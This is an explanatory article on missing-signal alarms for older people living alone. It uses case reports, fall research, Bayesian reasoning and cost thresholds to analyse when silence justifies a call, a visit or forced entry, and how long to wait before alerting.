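# How AI systems should act when an expected signal does not arrive

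## Alarms that sound when nothing happens

A person or device raises a missing-signal alarm when an expected event does not occur. For example, a woman who phones her sister every morning has not phoned, or a tap that always runs by eight has not run. People who care for the old and the sick rely on such alarms, and software can raise them too. They matter because people in serious trouble often cannot call for help, but they are difficult to design because most silences have a harmless cause.

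In Singapore in July 2026, an uncollected loaf of bread served as an alarm that nobody had planned. On Saturday 25 July, volunteers delivering bread to residents of Block 58 Lengkok Bahru, a public housing block, found the previous Saturday's loaf still hanging on the gate of a 78-year-old man who lived alone. They called the police, who found him motionless inside and pronounced him dead. A neighbour had last seen him on 16 July, according to AsiaOne's *Bread left hanging on gate for 1 week* (2026). The article gives no time of death, so it is unclear whether an earlier alarm would have saved him.

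The bread worked as an alarm because it came on a fixed day and because a man who is well takes his bread in. The *expected signal* is the event whose absence counts as evidence, here the man taking in his loaf. The *deadline* is the time that passes before anyone reacts to that absence. In Lengkok Bahru the deadline was seven days because the volunteers came weekly, though no one had chosen that figure. The same neighbour said that the man used to ride his bicycle every day, so a missed ride could have been an earlier signal, but it was nobody's task to notice one.

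He also had contact with other people. He had lived in the block for more than 40 years, his sister visited and helped him clean, and on 16 July he had gone downstairs to sing with other residents. Caroline Lim recounted this in The Straits Times' *Who notices when an elderly neighbour goes silent?* (2026) and argued that Singapore needs a system in which unexplained silence prompts someone to act.

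Delays longer than his are common elsewhere. Japanese police counted 76,941 people who lived alone and died at home in 2025, according to the Thai news site Sanook (2026). Of these, 28,398 were found on the presumed day of death or the day after, but 22,222, or 29 percent, were not found for at least eight days. Many may have died too suddenly for anyone to help, so the figures show how long a silence can last but are weak evidence of how many lives a faster alarm would save.

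A missing-signal alarm sounds when an expected signal does not arrive by a deadline, so a dead sensor, a lost phone or a week at a daughter's house can set it off just as a person lying on the floor would. A smoke detector sounds when it measures smoke, so its silence can mean either that all is well or that the battery is flat. The missing-signal alarm is slow, because it cannot sound until the deadline has passed, but the person in danger does not have to do anything to trigger it.

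### Four kinds of missing signal

The simplest kind is a missed scheduled check-in. AsiaOne's *73-year-old man found dead in Buangkok flat after missing work* (2026) describes a man in Buangkok, also in Singapore, who did not turn up for work for two days in June 2026. His employer went to the flat and then called the police, and the man was found dead. A work rota makes the silence easy to interpret because everyone involved knows when it began.

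Without a schedule, the observer has to know what is ordinary for the person. In June 2026, a neighbour in Bedok North noticed that a 66-year-old man had hung out no laundry for two days, which she found unusual (Mothership, *2 seniors found dead alone in Bedok North & Ang Mo Kio*, 2026). Her memory of when he usually did laundry served as a *baseline*, a record of a person's ordinary pattern. Software can keep a baseline too. *Emergency Detection in Smart Homes Using Inactivity Score* (Wilhelm and Wahl, 2024) describes a program that reads motion sensors or a water meter and raises an alarm when a stretch of inactivity is unusually long compared with those at the same time of day in previous weeks. On clean data from seven datasets, it took about five hours and 23 minutes on average to detect an emergency and raised 0.09 false alarms a day, or roughly one every eleven days.

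The third kind is silence in answer to a question. On 28 November 2026, a neighbour took lunch to an elderly man's flat in Ang Mo Kio, got no response at the door, opened a window and smelled decay, according to AsiaOne's *Lunch delivery turns grim as neighbour smells stench, finds man dead* (2026). A watch applies the same test when it detects a hard fall and asks its wearer to confirm that all is well. A *check-in prompt* is a question or countdown put to the person before anyone else is alerted. An unanswered prompt is usually stronger evidence than a quiet house, because the person had a direct reason to respond. Sleep, deafness and a phone in another room still explain many unanswered prompts.

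The fourth kind of silence is a measurement that nobody took. Hours on a hard floor can damage muscle, which then releases an enzyme, creatine kinase, that a blood test can detect. *Older patients presenting with a fall and long lie*, a review of hospital notes, covered 370 people over 80 who had come to an emergency department after a fall and a long time on the floor. The notes held no creatine kinase result for 128 of them (35 percent). A missing result may mean that a doctor judged the test unnecessary or that nobody thought of it, and the record looks the same either way. Hospital alerts for sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection, have the same problem.

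### What delay costs

Doctors call it a *long lie* when someone who has fallen stays on the floor for more than an hour. In *Inability to get up after falling, subsequent time on floor*, Fleming and Brayne (2008) followed 110 people aged over 90, most of them in Cambridge, for a year. They collected weekly reports by post and followed up each fall with a call or a visit. Sixty-six of the 110 fell, a total of 265 times, and in 82 percent of the falls the person was alone. Twenty of the 66 lay on the floor for an hour or more at least once. In 26 falls, the person was on the floor for more than two hours.

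Most of these people had a button or pendant to call for help, but they seldom used it. Fleming and Brayne counted 141 falls in which someone with an alarm was alone and unable to get up, and in 113 of them the person did not use the alarm. Of the 38 such falls that led to a long lie, the alarm went unused in 37. When people did press the button, only one or perhaps two of the 28 falls ended in a long lie. This comparison somewhat overstates the button's benefit, since people who can reach and press it are likely to be in better shape than those who cannot. Severe cognitive impairment was the only characteristic that predicted a long lie. People with it had about eight times the odds after adjustment, though the sample was small and the plausible range ran from two to 31 times.

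People often had practical reasons for not using their pendant alarms after a fall. One had put the pendant on the bedside table before undressing, fell, and lay there all night until somebody delivering a newspaper heard a voice through the doorbell intercom. Another's pendant had stopped working after a power cut. But one woman was wearing hers and didn't press it because she feared being taken into hospital, and another person who fell was annoyed at having to accept help at all. These cases support using an alarm that needs no button, but they also show that some people who stay silent after a fall do so on purpose.

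The figures on death come mainly from San Francisco. *Persons found in their homes helpless or dead* (Gurley and colleagues, 1996) covers 387 cases over twelve weeks in which the city's paramedics found someone at home helpless or dead. The median age was 73. According to *Grim Odds For Helpless Elderly*, an Associated Press report in The Spokesman-Review, paramedics typically got the call because somebody had noticed an elderly neighbour's mail piling up, so the city already relied on a rough kind of missing-signal alarm.

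Of the people whom the researchers estimated to have been helpless for less than an hour, 12 percent died, compared with 67 percent of those helpless for more than 72 hours. Some of that gap must come from the illness itself, since a massive stroke can both kill a person and keep them from reaching a telephone. Still, in 77 percent of cases the person was alive when help came, and an earlier alarm could have brought that help sooner. Of the survivors, 62 percent could not go back to living independently.

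It is harder to tell how much of the harm comes from the hours on the floor. *How dangerous are falls in old people at home?* (Wild, Nayak and Isaacs, 1981) reports a British survey of 125 people aged 65 and over who had fallen at home. Half of the 20 who lay for more than an hour died within six months. Most people in the survey had only trivial injuries, and the researchers linked the deaths to impaired mobility, among other things, which suggests that a long lie is partly a sign of frailty. In Fleming and Brayne's data, long lies were associated with serious injury, but an injury can be the reason a person stays down. The link between long lies and moving into a care home also weakened after adjustment for age, sex and mobility, and could then be due to chance.

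Researchers do not agree on how long a person must be on the floor after a fall for it to count as a "long lie". Kubitza, Schneider and Reuschenbach (2023), in *Concept of the term long lie*, reviewed 22 studies and found no standard concept, with cut-offs that included five minutes, fifteen minutes and an hour. When Kuczawski, Zwerger and colleagues interviewed 15 managers of English homes for *Managing “long lies” after falls in care homes*, the thresholds ran from one hour to more than six. An alarm's deadline ought to rest on knowledge of when waiting becomes dangerous. A study protocol, *Understanding The Scale, Impact, And Care Trajectory For Patients* (2026), calls the published evidence "sparse and outdated" and the link with mortality inconclusive. The study will analyse about 115,000 ambulance calls from one English region, an estimated 16,000 of them with a documented long lie,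 partly to work out when a long lie becomes harmful. It was still recruiting in May 2026, according to its entry in the British trial registry, ISRCTN's *Impact of having a long lie after a fall* (2025).

### Counting hits, false alarms and misses

How good an alarm system is depends on a few counts. Suppose a telecare service, which connects alarms and sensors in people's homes to a monitoring centre or to relatives, spends 100 days watching 1,000 people who live alone, for a total of 100,000 person-days. The numbers below are invented.

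| | Real emergency | No emergency | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alarm | 8 | 392 | 400 |
| No alarm | 2 | 99,598 | 99,600 |
| Total | 10 | 99,990 | 100,000 |

The *base rate* is how often the emergency happens in the monitored group, before anyone considers a signal. Here it is ten in 100,000 person-days, or about 37 a year for every 1,000 people. Gurley and colleagues found real rates of 3 per 1,000 a year at ages 60 to 64, 27 at 85 and over, and 123 among men of 85 and over who lived alone.

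*Sensitivity* is the share of real emergencies that the system catches, here eight out of ten, or 80 percent. *Positive predictive value* is the share of alarms that turn out to be real emergencies, here eight out of 400, or 2 percent. The other 392 are *false alarms*, roughly four a day that people must answer. The two emergencies in the bottom row are *missed events*, a term that also covers emergencies where the alarm came too late to help. Late alarms count as misses because a system that waited three days before every alarm would catch almost everyone but help few of them.

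Overall accuracy is a poor guide here because emergencies are rare. The invented system is right on 99.6 percent of person-days, but a system that never raised an alarm would be right on 99.99 percent. The next section works through the probabilities. At 0.09 false alarms a day, Wilhelm and Wahl's program would raise about 33 a year in a single home. By comparison, a man in Gurley and colleagues' highest-risk group could expect to be found helpless or dead about once in eight years.

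### Two ways of being wrong

An AI system may treat silence as an emergency when the person is only asleep or away, or has taken out the sensor's battery. The false alarm may lead to a needless phone call or a broken door. Repeated false alarms can also cause *alarm fatigue*, in which people answer more slowly or stop answering. Even the fear of false alarms can affect the person the alarm is meant to protect. One woman in Fleming and Brayne's study refused a personal alarm because she thought it would keep going off by mistake. She was already so afraid of pulling an alarm cord instead of a light cord in her flat that she often left the kitchen and bathroom lights off.

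The other error is to ignore real distress, and people who do so seldom feel they are making a decision. When the neighbour in Bedok North noticed a bad smell, she first thought that something had rotted in her own home. AsiaOne's *Neighbours spot days of uncollected deliveries, discover 71-year-old dead* (2026) reports that days of food deliveries had piled up outside the man's flat in Choa Chu Kang by the time neighbours discovered his death in September 2026. An uncollected meal has many ordinary explanations, and on any one day one of them is more likely than distress.

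A shorter deadline gets help to more people in time but disturbs more people who are fine, and a longer one does the reverse. When a signal is late, an AI system can check with the person first or wait another hour, but waiting risks leaving someone who has fallen without help. The system has to decide which error to risk while it is still uncertain whether the person needs help.

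## How silence becomes evidence, and when it justifies acting

Whether to call someone who has gone silent depends on how likely it is that they have come to harm, and on how bad a needless call would be compared with a missed emergency. Bayes' rule, the standard formula for revising a probability when evidence comes in, gives the probability of harm. Weighting each mistake's severity by its probability then shows whether calling or waiting has the lower expected loss.

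Suppose a woman in her nineties lives alone, and a sensor in her flat raises a missing-signal alarm when she has gone unusually long without moving. Assume that once every five years, on average, an emergency leaves her unable to get up or call for help, and that the sensor catches every such emergency. Assume too that it raises 0.09 false alarms a day, the rate that Wilhelm and Wahl's program reached on recordings that contained no emergencies.

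Once in five years is a high rate, but defensible at her age. In Fleming and Brayne's study, falls that left someone on the floor for more than two hours happened about once every four years per person. The San Francisco rate for everyone aged 85 and over, from *Persons found in their homes helpless or dead*, works out to once in 37 years.

### From a quiet flat to a probability

Odds express a probability as a ratio, so that a probability of 20 percent is odds of 1 to 4. In odds form, Bayes' rule is a single multiplication:

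odds of harm after the silence = odds of harm before it × (chance of this silence if she is harmed ÷ chance of this silence if she is not)

Statisticians call the fraction in brackets the *likelihood ratio*. One emergency in five years, or 1,825 days, means the odds of an emergency on any given day are 1 to 1,824. The chance of an alarm is 1 on a day when she is harmed and 0.09 on a day when she is not, so the likelihood ratio is 1 ÷ 0.09, or about 11. After an alarm, the odds are 11 to 1,824, or roughly 1 to 164, and the probability of harm is 0.6 percent. Counting alarms gives the same answer. In five years the sensor raises one real alarm and about 164 false ones, so one alarm in 165 is real.

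The alarm has made an emergency eleven times likelier, and there is still a 99.4 percent chance that she is fine. A sensor with fewer innocent alarms changes the picture a great deal:

| Innocent alarms a day | Probability of harm when the alarm sounds | Real alarms |
|---|---|---|
| 0.09 | 0.6% | 1 in 165 |
| 0.01 | 5% | 1 in 19 |
| 0.001 | 35% | 1 in 3 |

How likely an alarm is to be real depends as much on the person's risk of an emergency as on the sensor. At the San Francisco rate of 27 emergencies per 1,000 people a year, the sensor with 0.09 false alarms a day would detect a real emergency about once in every 1,220 alarms.

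The 0.09 covers all the innocent explanations for silence together, which are the mornings when she sleeps late, the days when she is at her daughter's and the days when the sensor's battery is flat. Silence is evidence of harm only to the extent that harm makes it more likely than these explanations do combined. People often consider only one of them ("she never sleeps past nine") and so overestimate the evidence. For the same reason, a regular habit makes a better expected signal than an irregular one. If she puts the kettle on 98 mornings in 100 when she is well, and never when she is hurt, an unused kettle has a likelihood ratio of 50. If she fetches the newspaper only every other day when she is well, a newspaper left on the mat has a ratio of 2.

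### How much an absence can show

Philosophers of science have argued over the same inference about fossils. Strevens (2008), in *Objective Evidence and Absence*, replies to Elliott Sober, who asked whether failing to find a fossil midway between two species counts against their having a common ancestor. Both accept that if finding the fossil would raise the probability of a common ancestor, not finding it must lower that probability, at least slightly. Likewise, if hearing the kettle in the flat is reassuring, not hearing it has to be a little worrying.

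How much an absence counts as evidence is harder to settle. A missing fossil may mean that the animal never existed, that no specimen fossilized, or that the expedition dug in the wrong place. Strevens points out that investigators weigh these possibilities differently, so they agree that the failed search counts for something but disagree about how much. He uses this to interpret the slogan "absence of evidence is not evidence of absence", and grants that the view behind it may go too far.

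The same disagreement can arise when a flat goes silent. A call handler who knows only the average rate of innocent alarms puts the probability of harm at 0.6 percent. The woman's daughter knows that her mother has no plans to go out and that the sensor has a new battery. If that rules out two thirds of the innocent explanations, the daughter should put the probability at 1.8 percent. Both have reasoned correctly from what they know. Unlike a fossil bed, a monitored home goes silent repeatedly. At 33 innocent alarms a year, a service can soon count how many came from outings and how many from batteries. Emergencies are too rare in any one home to count this way, so the service must still partly guess how likely silence is when someone has come to harm.

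Strevens also sets aside the expedition whose truck broke down on the way, since a dig that never took place gives no evidence about fossils. Likewise, a dead sensor is silent whether or not she is hurt, so the likelihood ratio is 1 and the odds stay at 1 to 1,824. It is therefore worth checking whether the sensor was working before drawing a conclusion from its silence.

### When the probability is high enough to act

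A response can be worth making at 0.6 percent, because a phone call is cheap and a day on the floor is not. Let B be the harm that a response averts if she is in trouble, and C the cost of making the same response when she is fine. If the probability of harm is p, acting gains B with probability p and wastes C with probability 1 − p. Acting beats doing nothing when

p × B > (1 − p) × C, which is the same as p > C ÷ (B + C).

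Pauker and Kassirer worked out this rule for medical treatment in 1975 and built on it in *The threshold approach to clinical decision making* (1980). In *The threshold model revisited* (2018), Djulbegovic, Hozo and colleagues note that doctors have not used it widely. They write it in the equivalent form 1 ÷ (1 + B/H), where H is the harm of treating someone who does not have the disease. In both forms, B and the cost are differences. B is how much better off she is with help than without it, so B is zero if the response brings no help, however grave the emergency.

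Each response has its own C and so its own threshold. Suppose, for illustration, that the thresholds are 0.1 percent for a phone call, 1 percent for a neighbour's visit and 5 percent for forced entry. A threshold of 0.1 percent means that averting the harm is worth 999 needless calls, and a threshold of 5 percent means that it is worth 19 needlessly broken doors.

*Escalation* means moving to a more intrusive response. At 0.6 percent, the alarm in the example justifies only a phone call. If the call would go unanswered 95 percent of the time when she is hurt and 30 percent of the time when all is well, an unanswered call has a likelihood ratio of 95 ÷ 30, a little over 3. It raises the probability to 1.9 percent, which is enough to justify a visit. The neighbour gets no answer at the door, but can see through the letterbox that her coat and stick are in the hall. If such a report is five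 times as likely when she is hurt as when she is fine, the probability rises to about 9 percent, which is above the threshold for forced entry.

If she answers the phone in her usual voice, the probability that she is in trouble falls well below 0.1 percent. A call like this would end seven in ten false alarms. At a probability of 9 percent, however, responders break down about ten doors unnecessarily for every person they find in trouble. Anyone who finds that unacceptable needs a threshold above 5 percent.

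Applying the thresholds mechanically can also lead to a bad decision. With a sensor that raises only 0.01 innocent alarms a day, the first alarm puts the probability at 5.2 percent, and following the rule would mean breaking down the door before anybody had phoned. The rule fails here because it compares forced entry with doing nothing, when a quick and easy test is available. Pauker and Kassirer used two thresholds for this reason, a lower one for testing and a higher one for treating without further tests. Here the test is a phone call that takes a minute. The probability rises to about 15 percent if she doesn't answer and drops to 0.4 percent if she does.

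Horvitz's *Principles of Mixed-Initiative User Interfaces* describes the same structure in LookOut, a program that read a user's email and offered to make calendar entries. LookOut estimated the probability that the user wanted an appointment. Below one threshold it did nothing, above a higher one it opened the calendar and filled in the entry, and between the two it asked. Asking suits the middle range because a needless question does less harm than a needless action, though asking is slower than acting when the user does want the appointment. The thresholds also shift with circumstances. Interrupting someone deep in another task is more disruptive, so the program should be surer before it does so, just as a person should be surer before phoning someone at three in the morning.

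When a machine on a computer network goes silent, it may have crashed or it may only be slow. Commonly, each machine sends a regular message, called a *heartbeat*, and another machine suspects a crash when one is late. *The ϕ Accrual Failure Detector* (Hayashibara, Défago and colleagues, 2004) replaces the usual yes-or-no answer with a suspicion level that rises as the silence continues and returns to zero when the machine is heard from again. In the paper's example, a master computer stops sending new jobs to a silent worker at a low level of suspicion, gives its unfinished jobs to others at a moderate level, and removes it from its list of workers at a high one. In a week-long test on a link between Japan and Switzerland, with about ten heartbeats a second, the detector did as well as earlier ones that adapt to the network.

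The detector calculates the suspicion level from past arrival times, so it measures how unusual the silence is and ignores how often machines crash. Engineers can usually accept this when heartbeats arrive ten times a second and precautions are easy to take. But for someone living alone who has one emergency in five years, ignoring the base rate would make a 0.6 percent probability look far more alarming.

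### Why a second unanswered call adds so little

When the first call goes unanswered, most people's instinct is to ring again. A second missed call is weaker evidence than the first, because if she is out, she will miss both. Multiplying by the same likelihood ratio again would wrongly raise the probability from 1.9 to 5.8 percent, enough to justify breaking the door.

Suppose she is away on 25 percent of innocent alarms. On the other 75 percent she is at home but misses one call in fifteen because she is asleep or in the bath, which adds another 5 percent on which a call goes unanswered. Two calls in a row would then go unanswered on 25.3 percent of innocent alarms, not much lower than the 30 percent for one call. If she is hurt and could not reach the telephone at ten o'clock, she probably can't reach it at a quarter past. Two unanswered calls therefore have a likelihood ratio of 3.75,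 compared with 3.2 for one, and the probability of harm is 2.2 percent. Fifty unanswered calls would not raise it above 2.3 percent.

A check that separates "away" from "hurt" does much better. Suppose a sensor on the front door can tell whether she has gone out, and is right 95 percent of the time. After one unanswered call:

| Next check | Probability of harm |
|---|---|
| None | 1.9% |
| Second call, also unanswered | 2.2% |
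| Door sensor: she has not gone out | 8.4% |
| Door sensor: she has gone out | 0.12% |

Either reading from the door sensor would change what happens next, but the second call would not. In the example, the neighbour's report had fivefold weight because of the coat and stick in the hall, which make an outing unlikely. If the neighbour had only knocked and heard nothing, the report would have added little to the evidence from the unanswered telephone.

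In Medical Xpress' *Innovation in elder-care on the horizon* (2016), Ingrid Zukerman of Monash University described her team's plan for a monitoring system that would ask the person to wave at a motion detector before it alerted a carer. A wave would prevent false alarms when the person was only sitting still, but the system would detect no wave if the flat was empty or if the person was too injured to respond. It would still need some way to tell whether the person was home.

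Geologists reason in a similar way when they cannot find expected traces in the rock. In *When Should Absence of Evidence Be Evidence of Absence?*, Brewer objects to the view that an absence counts as evidence only when people had strong reason to expect a find, since geologists often draw on absences without such an expectation. He argues that appeals to absence are justified because they give researchers a framework for investigating the surrounding assumptions. This account also fits a missing-signal alarm. At 0.6 percent, the silence is a poor reason to conclude that she is hurt, but it justifies checking whether she is out or the battery is flat. Bayes' rule supports the same checks and also ranks them.

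Calling repeatedly is like digging in the same spot. On the strict view that Strevens describes, a fruitless search is not objective evidence that something doesn't exist unless it has covered the whole area. A flat is small enough to search completely, and someone who has checked every room doesn't need a likelihood ratio to conclude that what they were looking for isn't there.

### How long to wait

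The rule p > C ÷ (B + C) compares acting now with not acting at all. It leaves out the option of waiting another hour to see whether she gets up. Most harmless silences end by themselves, so waiting filters them out without disturbing anyone who is well, but if she is on the floor, it leaves her there for another hour.

Let T be the deadline in hours, f(T) the number of innocent alarms a year at that deadline, r the number of emergencies a year, C the cost of an innocent alarm and k the harm done by each hour of delay. The expected cost of a year's monitoring is

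cost(T) = C × f(T) + r × k × T.

The part with f(T) falls as the deadline grows and the part with k rises. The formula uses the full T as the wait in every emergency, as if she always fell just after her last movement. If she falls later, the wait is shorter by the time between that movement and the fall. This reduction is the same for every deadline, so the best deadline doesn't change.

Suppose that innocent alarms shrink by the same proportion with each extra hour, so that f(T) = F × e^(−T/τ), where F sets the overall number of innocent alarms and τ (tau) is the number of hours it takes to cut them to about 37 percent. Setting the slope of the cost to zero gives the best deadline:

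T* = τ × ln(C × F ÷ (r × k × τ)).

In the example, assume that a five-hour deadline gives the 0.09 innocent alarms a day, that every three further hours cut them tenfold (so τ is 1.3 hours), and that an hour's delay in an emergency is as bad as 20 needless phone calls. The best deadline is then about 7.4 hours. For someone with a tenth of her risk, it is 10.4 hours. The table gives the yearly cost in units of one needless call:

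| Deadline | Innocent alarms a year | Cost, one emergency in 5 years | Cost, one emergency in 50 years |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 hours | 33 | 53 | 35 |
| 8 hours | 3.3 | 35 | 6.5 |
| 11 hours | 0.3 | 44 | 4.7 |
| 14 hours | 0.03 | 56 | 5.6 |

The best deadline gets shorter as risk rises, but only logarithmically. Ten times the risk shortens it by three hours, and twice the risk by 54 minutes. A service that misjudges someone's risk by a factor of two therefore loses little. Using one deadline for everybody leads to larger losses. If that deadline were five hours, the low-risk person's loss would be seven times the minimum, almost all of it from needless calls.

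At 7.4 hours, about one alarm in 27 (3.7 percent) is real. The threshold for a phone call is only 0.1 percent because it compares calling with leaving her until somebody happens to come by. Whether to call now or in an hour is a closer decision, because waiting adds at most an hour to her time on the floor and there is a good chance that she will get up in the meantime.

B also depends on how soon somebody would have come anyway. Horvitz, Jacobs and Hovel (2013) worked this out for email notifications in *Attention-Sensitive Alerting*. The value of an alert is the rate at which delay does harm, multiplied by the time until the user would have looked at the inbox unprompted, less the harm already done by the time the alert arrives. The system should interrupt when that value exceeds the cost of the interruption. For the woman in the flat, at 20 calls' worth of harm an hour, B is about 1,000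 calls if she would otherwise lie there for 50 hours. If a carer comes every day, the average wait is 12 hours, B is 240 calls, and the threshold for a phone call rises to 0.4 percent. If her only regular visitor is a volunteer who comes once a week, the average wait is three and a half days and the threshold falls to 0.06 percent.

According to *Multi-stream Quickest Change Detection* (2026), a review of methods for spotting a change in a stream of data, Shiryaev proposed minimising the probability of a false alarm plus a weight times the expected delay. He proved that if the change has the same chance of arriving at each step, the best policy is to keep updating the probability that it has happened and raise the alarm when that probability crosses a fixed threshold. Waiting a fixed number of hours only approximates this policy. Eight silent hours in a flat are probably sleep if they begin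 at eleven at night, but much more worrying if they begin at nine in the morning, so a rule based on probability would wait longer at night.

The assumptions about f and k may be wrong. The best deadline depends on how quickly innocent silences become rarer as they get longer, which has to be measured. *Statistical models for unobtrusively detecting abnormal periods of inactivity in older adults* (Zukerman, Moshtaghi and Russell, 2025) offers three models of how long periods of inactivity last, based on sensor readings. If long silences are more common than the exponential formula predicts, for instance because people go away for the weekend, waiting longer rules out fewer innocent silences than the table suggests.

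The harm done by each hour of delay is the least reliable of these estimates. In San Francisco, people who had been helpless for more than 72 hours died much more often than those helpless for less than one. If the wait alone explained that gap, each hour would reduce the chance of survival by about 0.8 percentage points. The true figure is probably lower, because illness accounts for part of the gap. The harm may also vary from hour to hour, and the deadline should depend on the harm done in the hours around it. If a stroke has done most of its damage by the third hour, moving the alarm from the eighth hour to the seventh gains little.

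### Where B and C come from

A broken door, a fright and a neighbour's lost morning share no natural unit with a death or the end of independent life. Horvitz allowed for this in LookOut by letting users either state the value of each outcome or choose the two thresholds, and he observed that a directly chosen threshold still implies a set of values. Someone setting up an alarm could therefore say how many needlessly broken doors she would accept for each time forced entry saved her from a day on the floor. If her answer is n, her threshold for forced entry is 1 ÷ (n + 1), so an answer of 19 gives 5 percent.

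Her answer can reverse the decision. Djulbegovic and colleagues include in the treatment threshold a term for how heavily a patient weighs the harms of treatment against those of the disease, since two patients with identical test results may reasonably choose differently. If the woman in the example minds forced entry three times as much as the 5 percent threshold assumes, her threshold is nearly 14 percent, and the 9 percent probability after the neighbour's report no longer justifies breaking in.

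That is a strong argument for letting the person decide how much weight to give the burdens that fall on her, and for asking while she is well. But C also includes the burdens on the neighbour who climbs the stairs and the operator who makes the call. Each needless alarm makes them a little less likely to hurry next time, which harms other people on the same service. A woman who would happily accept a call every hour can't commit her neighbour to a visit every week. The company that runs the alarm isn't a neutral judge either. It may fear blame for a missed death more than for a hundred broken doors, or it may care mainly about the wages of the people who answer the calls. If it sets the thresholds itself, publishing them would at least let customers see which mistake it prefers to make.

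Djulbegovic and colleagues also warn against counting the same harm twice. They show that the usual formula fails when the definition of a disease includes the outcome that treatment should prevent. A telecare service would make this mistake if it counted only falls that led to long lies as emergencies. A quicker alarm would then appear to lower the risk of an emergency, when in fact it had shortened the time on the floor. It is safer to define the emergency as a fall from which she could not get up, and to count the hours on the floor in B.

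Some of these harms are easier to reduce than to estimate. If a neighbour has a key, going in needlessly means a fright and an apology instead of a broken door. Suppose that is a fifth as bad as forcing the door. The threshold for going in then drops from a 5 percent chance that something is wrong to about 1 percent. A single unanswered call puts the chance at 1.9 percent, which is enough to justify the neighbour unlocking the door and looking.

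## Setting the deadline: fixed rules and learned routines

Several current schemes use one round number as the deadline for everybody instead of calculating the best one. Researchers have also written software that uses past sensor readings to set a separate deadline for each home, and often for each hour of the day.

### One deadline for everyone

The city of Hefei in eastern China puts sensors on the front doors of people over 80 and others who need extra help. If a door does not open or close for 24 hours, the system sends a lower-level alert, and at 48 hours it sends a higher-level one. Both go to the person's children and to community workers. By October 2026 the city was monitoring more than 13,100 people, according to 央视新闻's *智能门锁、用水检测预警 科技助力守护老人居家安全* (2026), a report from the news service of China's state broadcaster.

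On 15 June 2026 the system reported that Dong Xuehua, who lives alone, had not used her door for more than 48 hours. Community workers rang her several times, got no answer, and went to check on her. Her relatives then told them that she was in hospital with lung trouble. She already had help, so the alert could do nothing for her.

Door use is easy to record but gives only a rough idea of how someone is. Suppose a woman goes out at ten every morning and comes home at eleven. If a 24-hour limit runs from her last use of the door, an alert goes out the next day if she leaves more than an hour late or stays in because of rain. After a fall at home, she might wait nearly 24 hours for an alert if she fell while taking off her coat, and only about an hour if she fell just before her next outing. If falls are equally likely at any time, the average wait is about 12 hours.

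Xinhua's *From smart sensors to AI robots, technology transforming China's elderly care* (2026) reports that the devices in Hefei's Luyang district cover more than 600 people and generate around a dozen alerts a day, or about one per person every 50 days. The count includes smoke detectors, so the door sensors' share is smaller. Someone who stayed in one day in ten, with no visitors, would set off the 24-hour alert about three times a month, so most of these residents presumably go out or have somebody come to the door nearly every day. At Luyang's rate, the 13,100 people covered across the city would generate about 260 alerts a day.

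In Shanghai's Putuo district, an operator phones the resident when a home's water meter records less than 0.01 cubic metres in a day (ten litres, or one or two toilet flushes). If nobody answers, the operator asks the family and the neighbourhood committee to visit. The monitoring platform logged 953 of these alerts in a recent month, about 31 a day. Its manager told 央视新闻 that the main causes were travel, temporary stays with children and urgent hospital admissions. The news report doesn't give the number of monitored homes, so the alert rate can't be compared with Luyang's. It also doesn't say whether any of the alerts led to someone who still needed help.

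All three causes leave the home empty. Adjusting the deadline would prevent few of these alerts, because a fortnight's holiday outlasts any deadline short enough to be useful. Knowing that the resident had gone out would prevent many more. Daily totals also delay alerts. If the platform adds up each day's use at midnight, a woman who uses ten litres before breakfast and falls at nine in the morning will not have a total below the limit until the end of the following day, 39 hours after the fall.

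Check-in apps need no sensors. Users of "Are You Dead?", which topped Apple's chart of paid apps in China in January 2026, tap a button once a day. If they miss two days in a row, the app e-mails an emergency contact on the third day, as Ng describes in *‘Are You Dead?’* (2026). Waiting for a second miss prevents many false alarms from forgetfulness. If someone forgets one tap in 20, and each day is independent, alerting after a single miss would send the contact about 17 false alarms a year, while alerting after two would send about one.

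The extra day delays the alert. Someone who taps at nine on Monday and collapses at ten misses the check-ins on Tuesday and Wednesday, and the contact gets the e-mail on Thursday. One commenter thought an e-mail on the third day would more likely serve as a "death notification". Many people in China seldom check their e-mail, so the makers said in January that they were considering text messages too.

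Whether three days is too long depends on what the user wants from the alarm. Michigan Public's *Here's why people say they're using 'Are You Dead?'* (2026) describes a Dutch crime-scene cleaner who built a similar app, Alone, partly so that people who die alone are not left undiscovered for weeks or months, and three days is soon enough for that. A woman in Syracuse, New York, uses another app, Snug Safety, because she worried about what would happen to her two dogs and two cats, which could not wait as long. A person with a broken hip needs help within hours.

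### The longest usual silence

Some early home monitors used a shorter fixed rule, raising an alert after five hours without activity during a "daytime" that was the same for every resident. Residents were supposed to press a button when they went out and again when they came home, but they often forgot, which led to many false alerts, according to General Electric's patent *System and method for determining periods of interest in home of persons*.

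Cuddihy, Weisenberg and colleagues (2007), in *Algorithm to automatically detect abnormally long periods of inactivity in a home*, replaced the fixed time limit with one that software calculates from each home's motion-sensor record. They tuned the method on 650 days of data from the homes of four older people.

In the General Electric patent, software divides the day into 48 half-hour slots and records how long the home has been quiet at each one. For each slot, it takes the longest such silence in the past 30 to 90 days and adds a buffer. In the patent's example, the longest silence at 9:30 in the morning is 74 minutes and the buffer is 90 minutes, so a silence at 9:30 must exceed 164 minutes before it counts as unusual. It must also exceed the limits for neighbouring slots. The limit at 9:00 is 104 minutes, from a longest silence of 44 minutes and a buffer of 60, so it makes no difference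 in this case.

The neighbouring slots matter when a person's activity changes abruptly at a set time. Suppose a woman's last movement each night is at eleven and she has always got up at 7:55. The longest silence on record is eight and a half hours at 7:30, but only five minutes at 8:00. One morning she sleeps until 8:05. If the software used only the 8:00 slot, her nine hours of silence would set off an alert, even with a 90-minute buffer. Because it also uses the 7:30 slot, which allows nine and three quarter hours with a 75-minute buffer, it sends no alert. By 9:00 the software no longer counts the 7:30 slot as a neighbour, so it sends an alert if she still hasn't moved.

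The patent also suggests larger buffers during the hours when the home is usually quietest. Otherwise a resident who normally gets up for a glass of water could set off an alert by sleeping through the night.

If the front door opens and no movement follows, the software treats the resident as away and leaves that silence out of the record. Otherwise, a single two-day trip starting at noon would add a silence of more than 40 hours to the record for eight in the morning, and almost no later silence at that hour would look unusual. The software also leaves out any silence that set off an alert, since including it would make the next unusual silence harder to detect. Discarding old data lets the deadline follow a changing routine, though with a delay.

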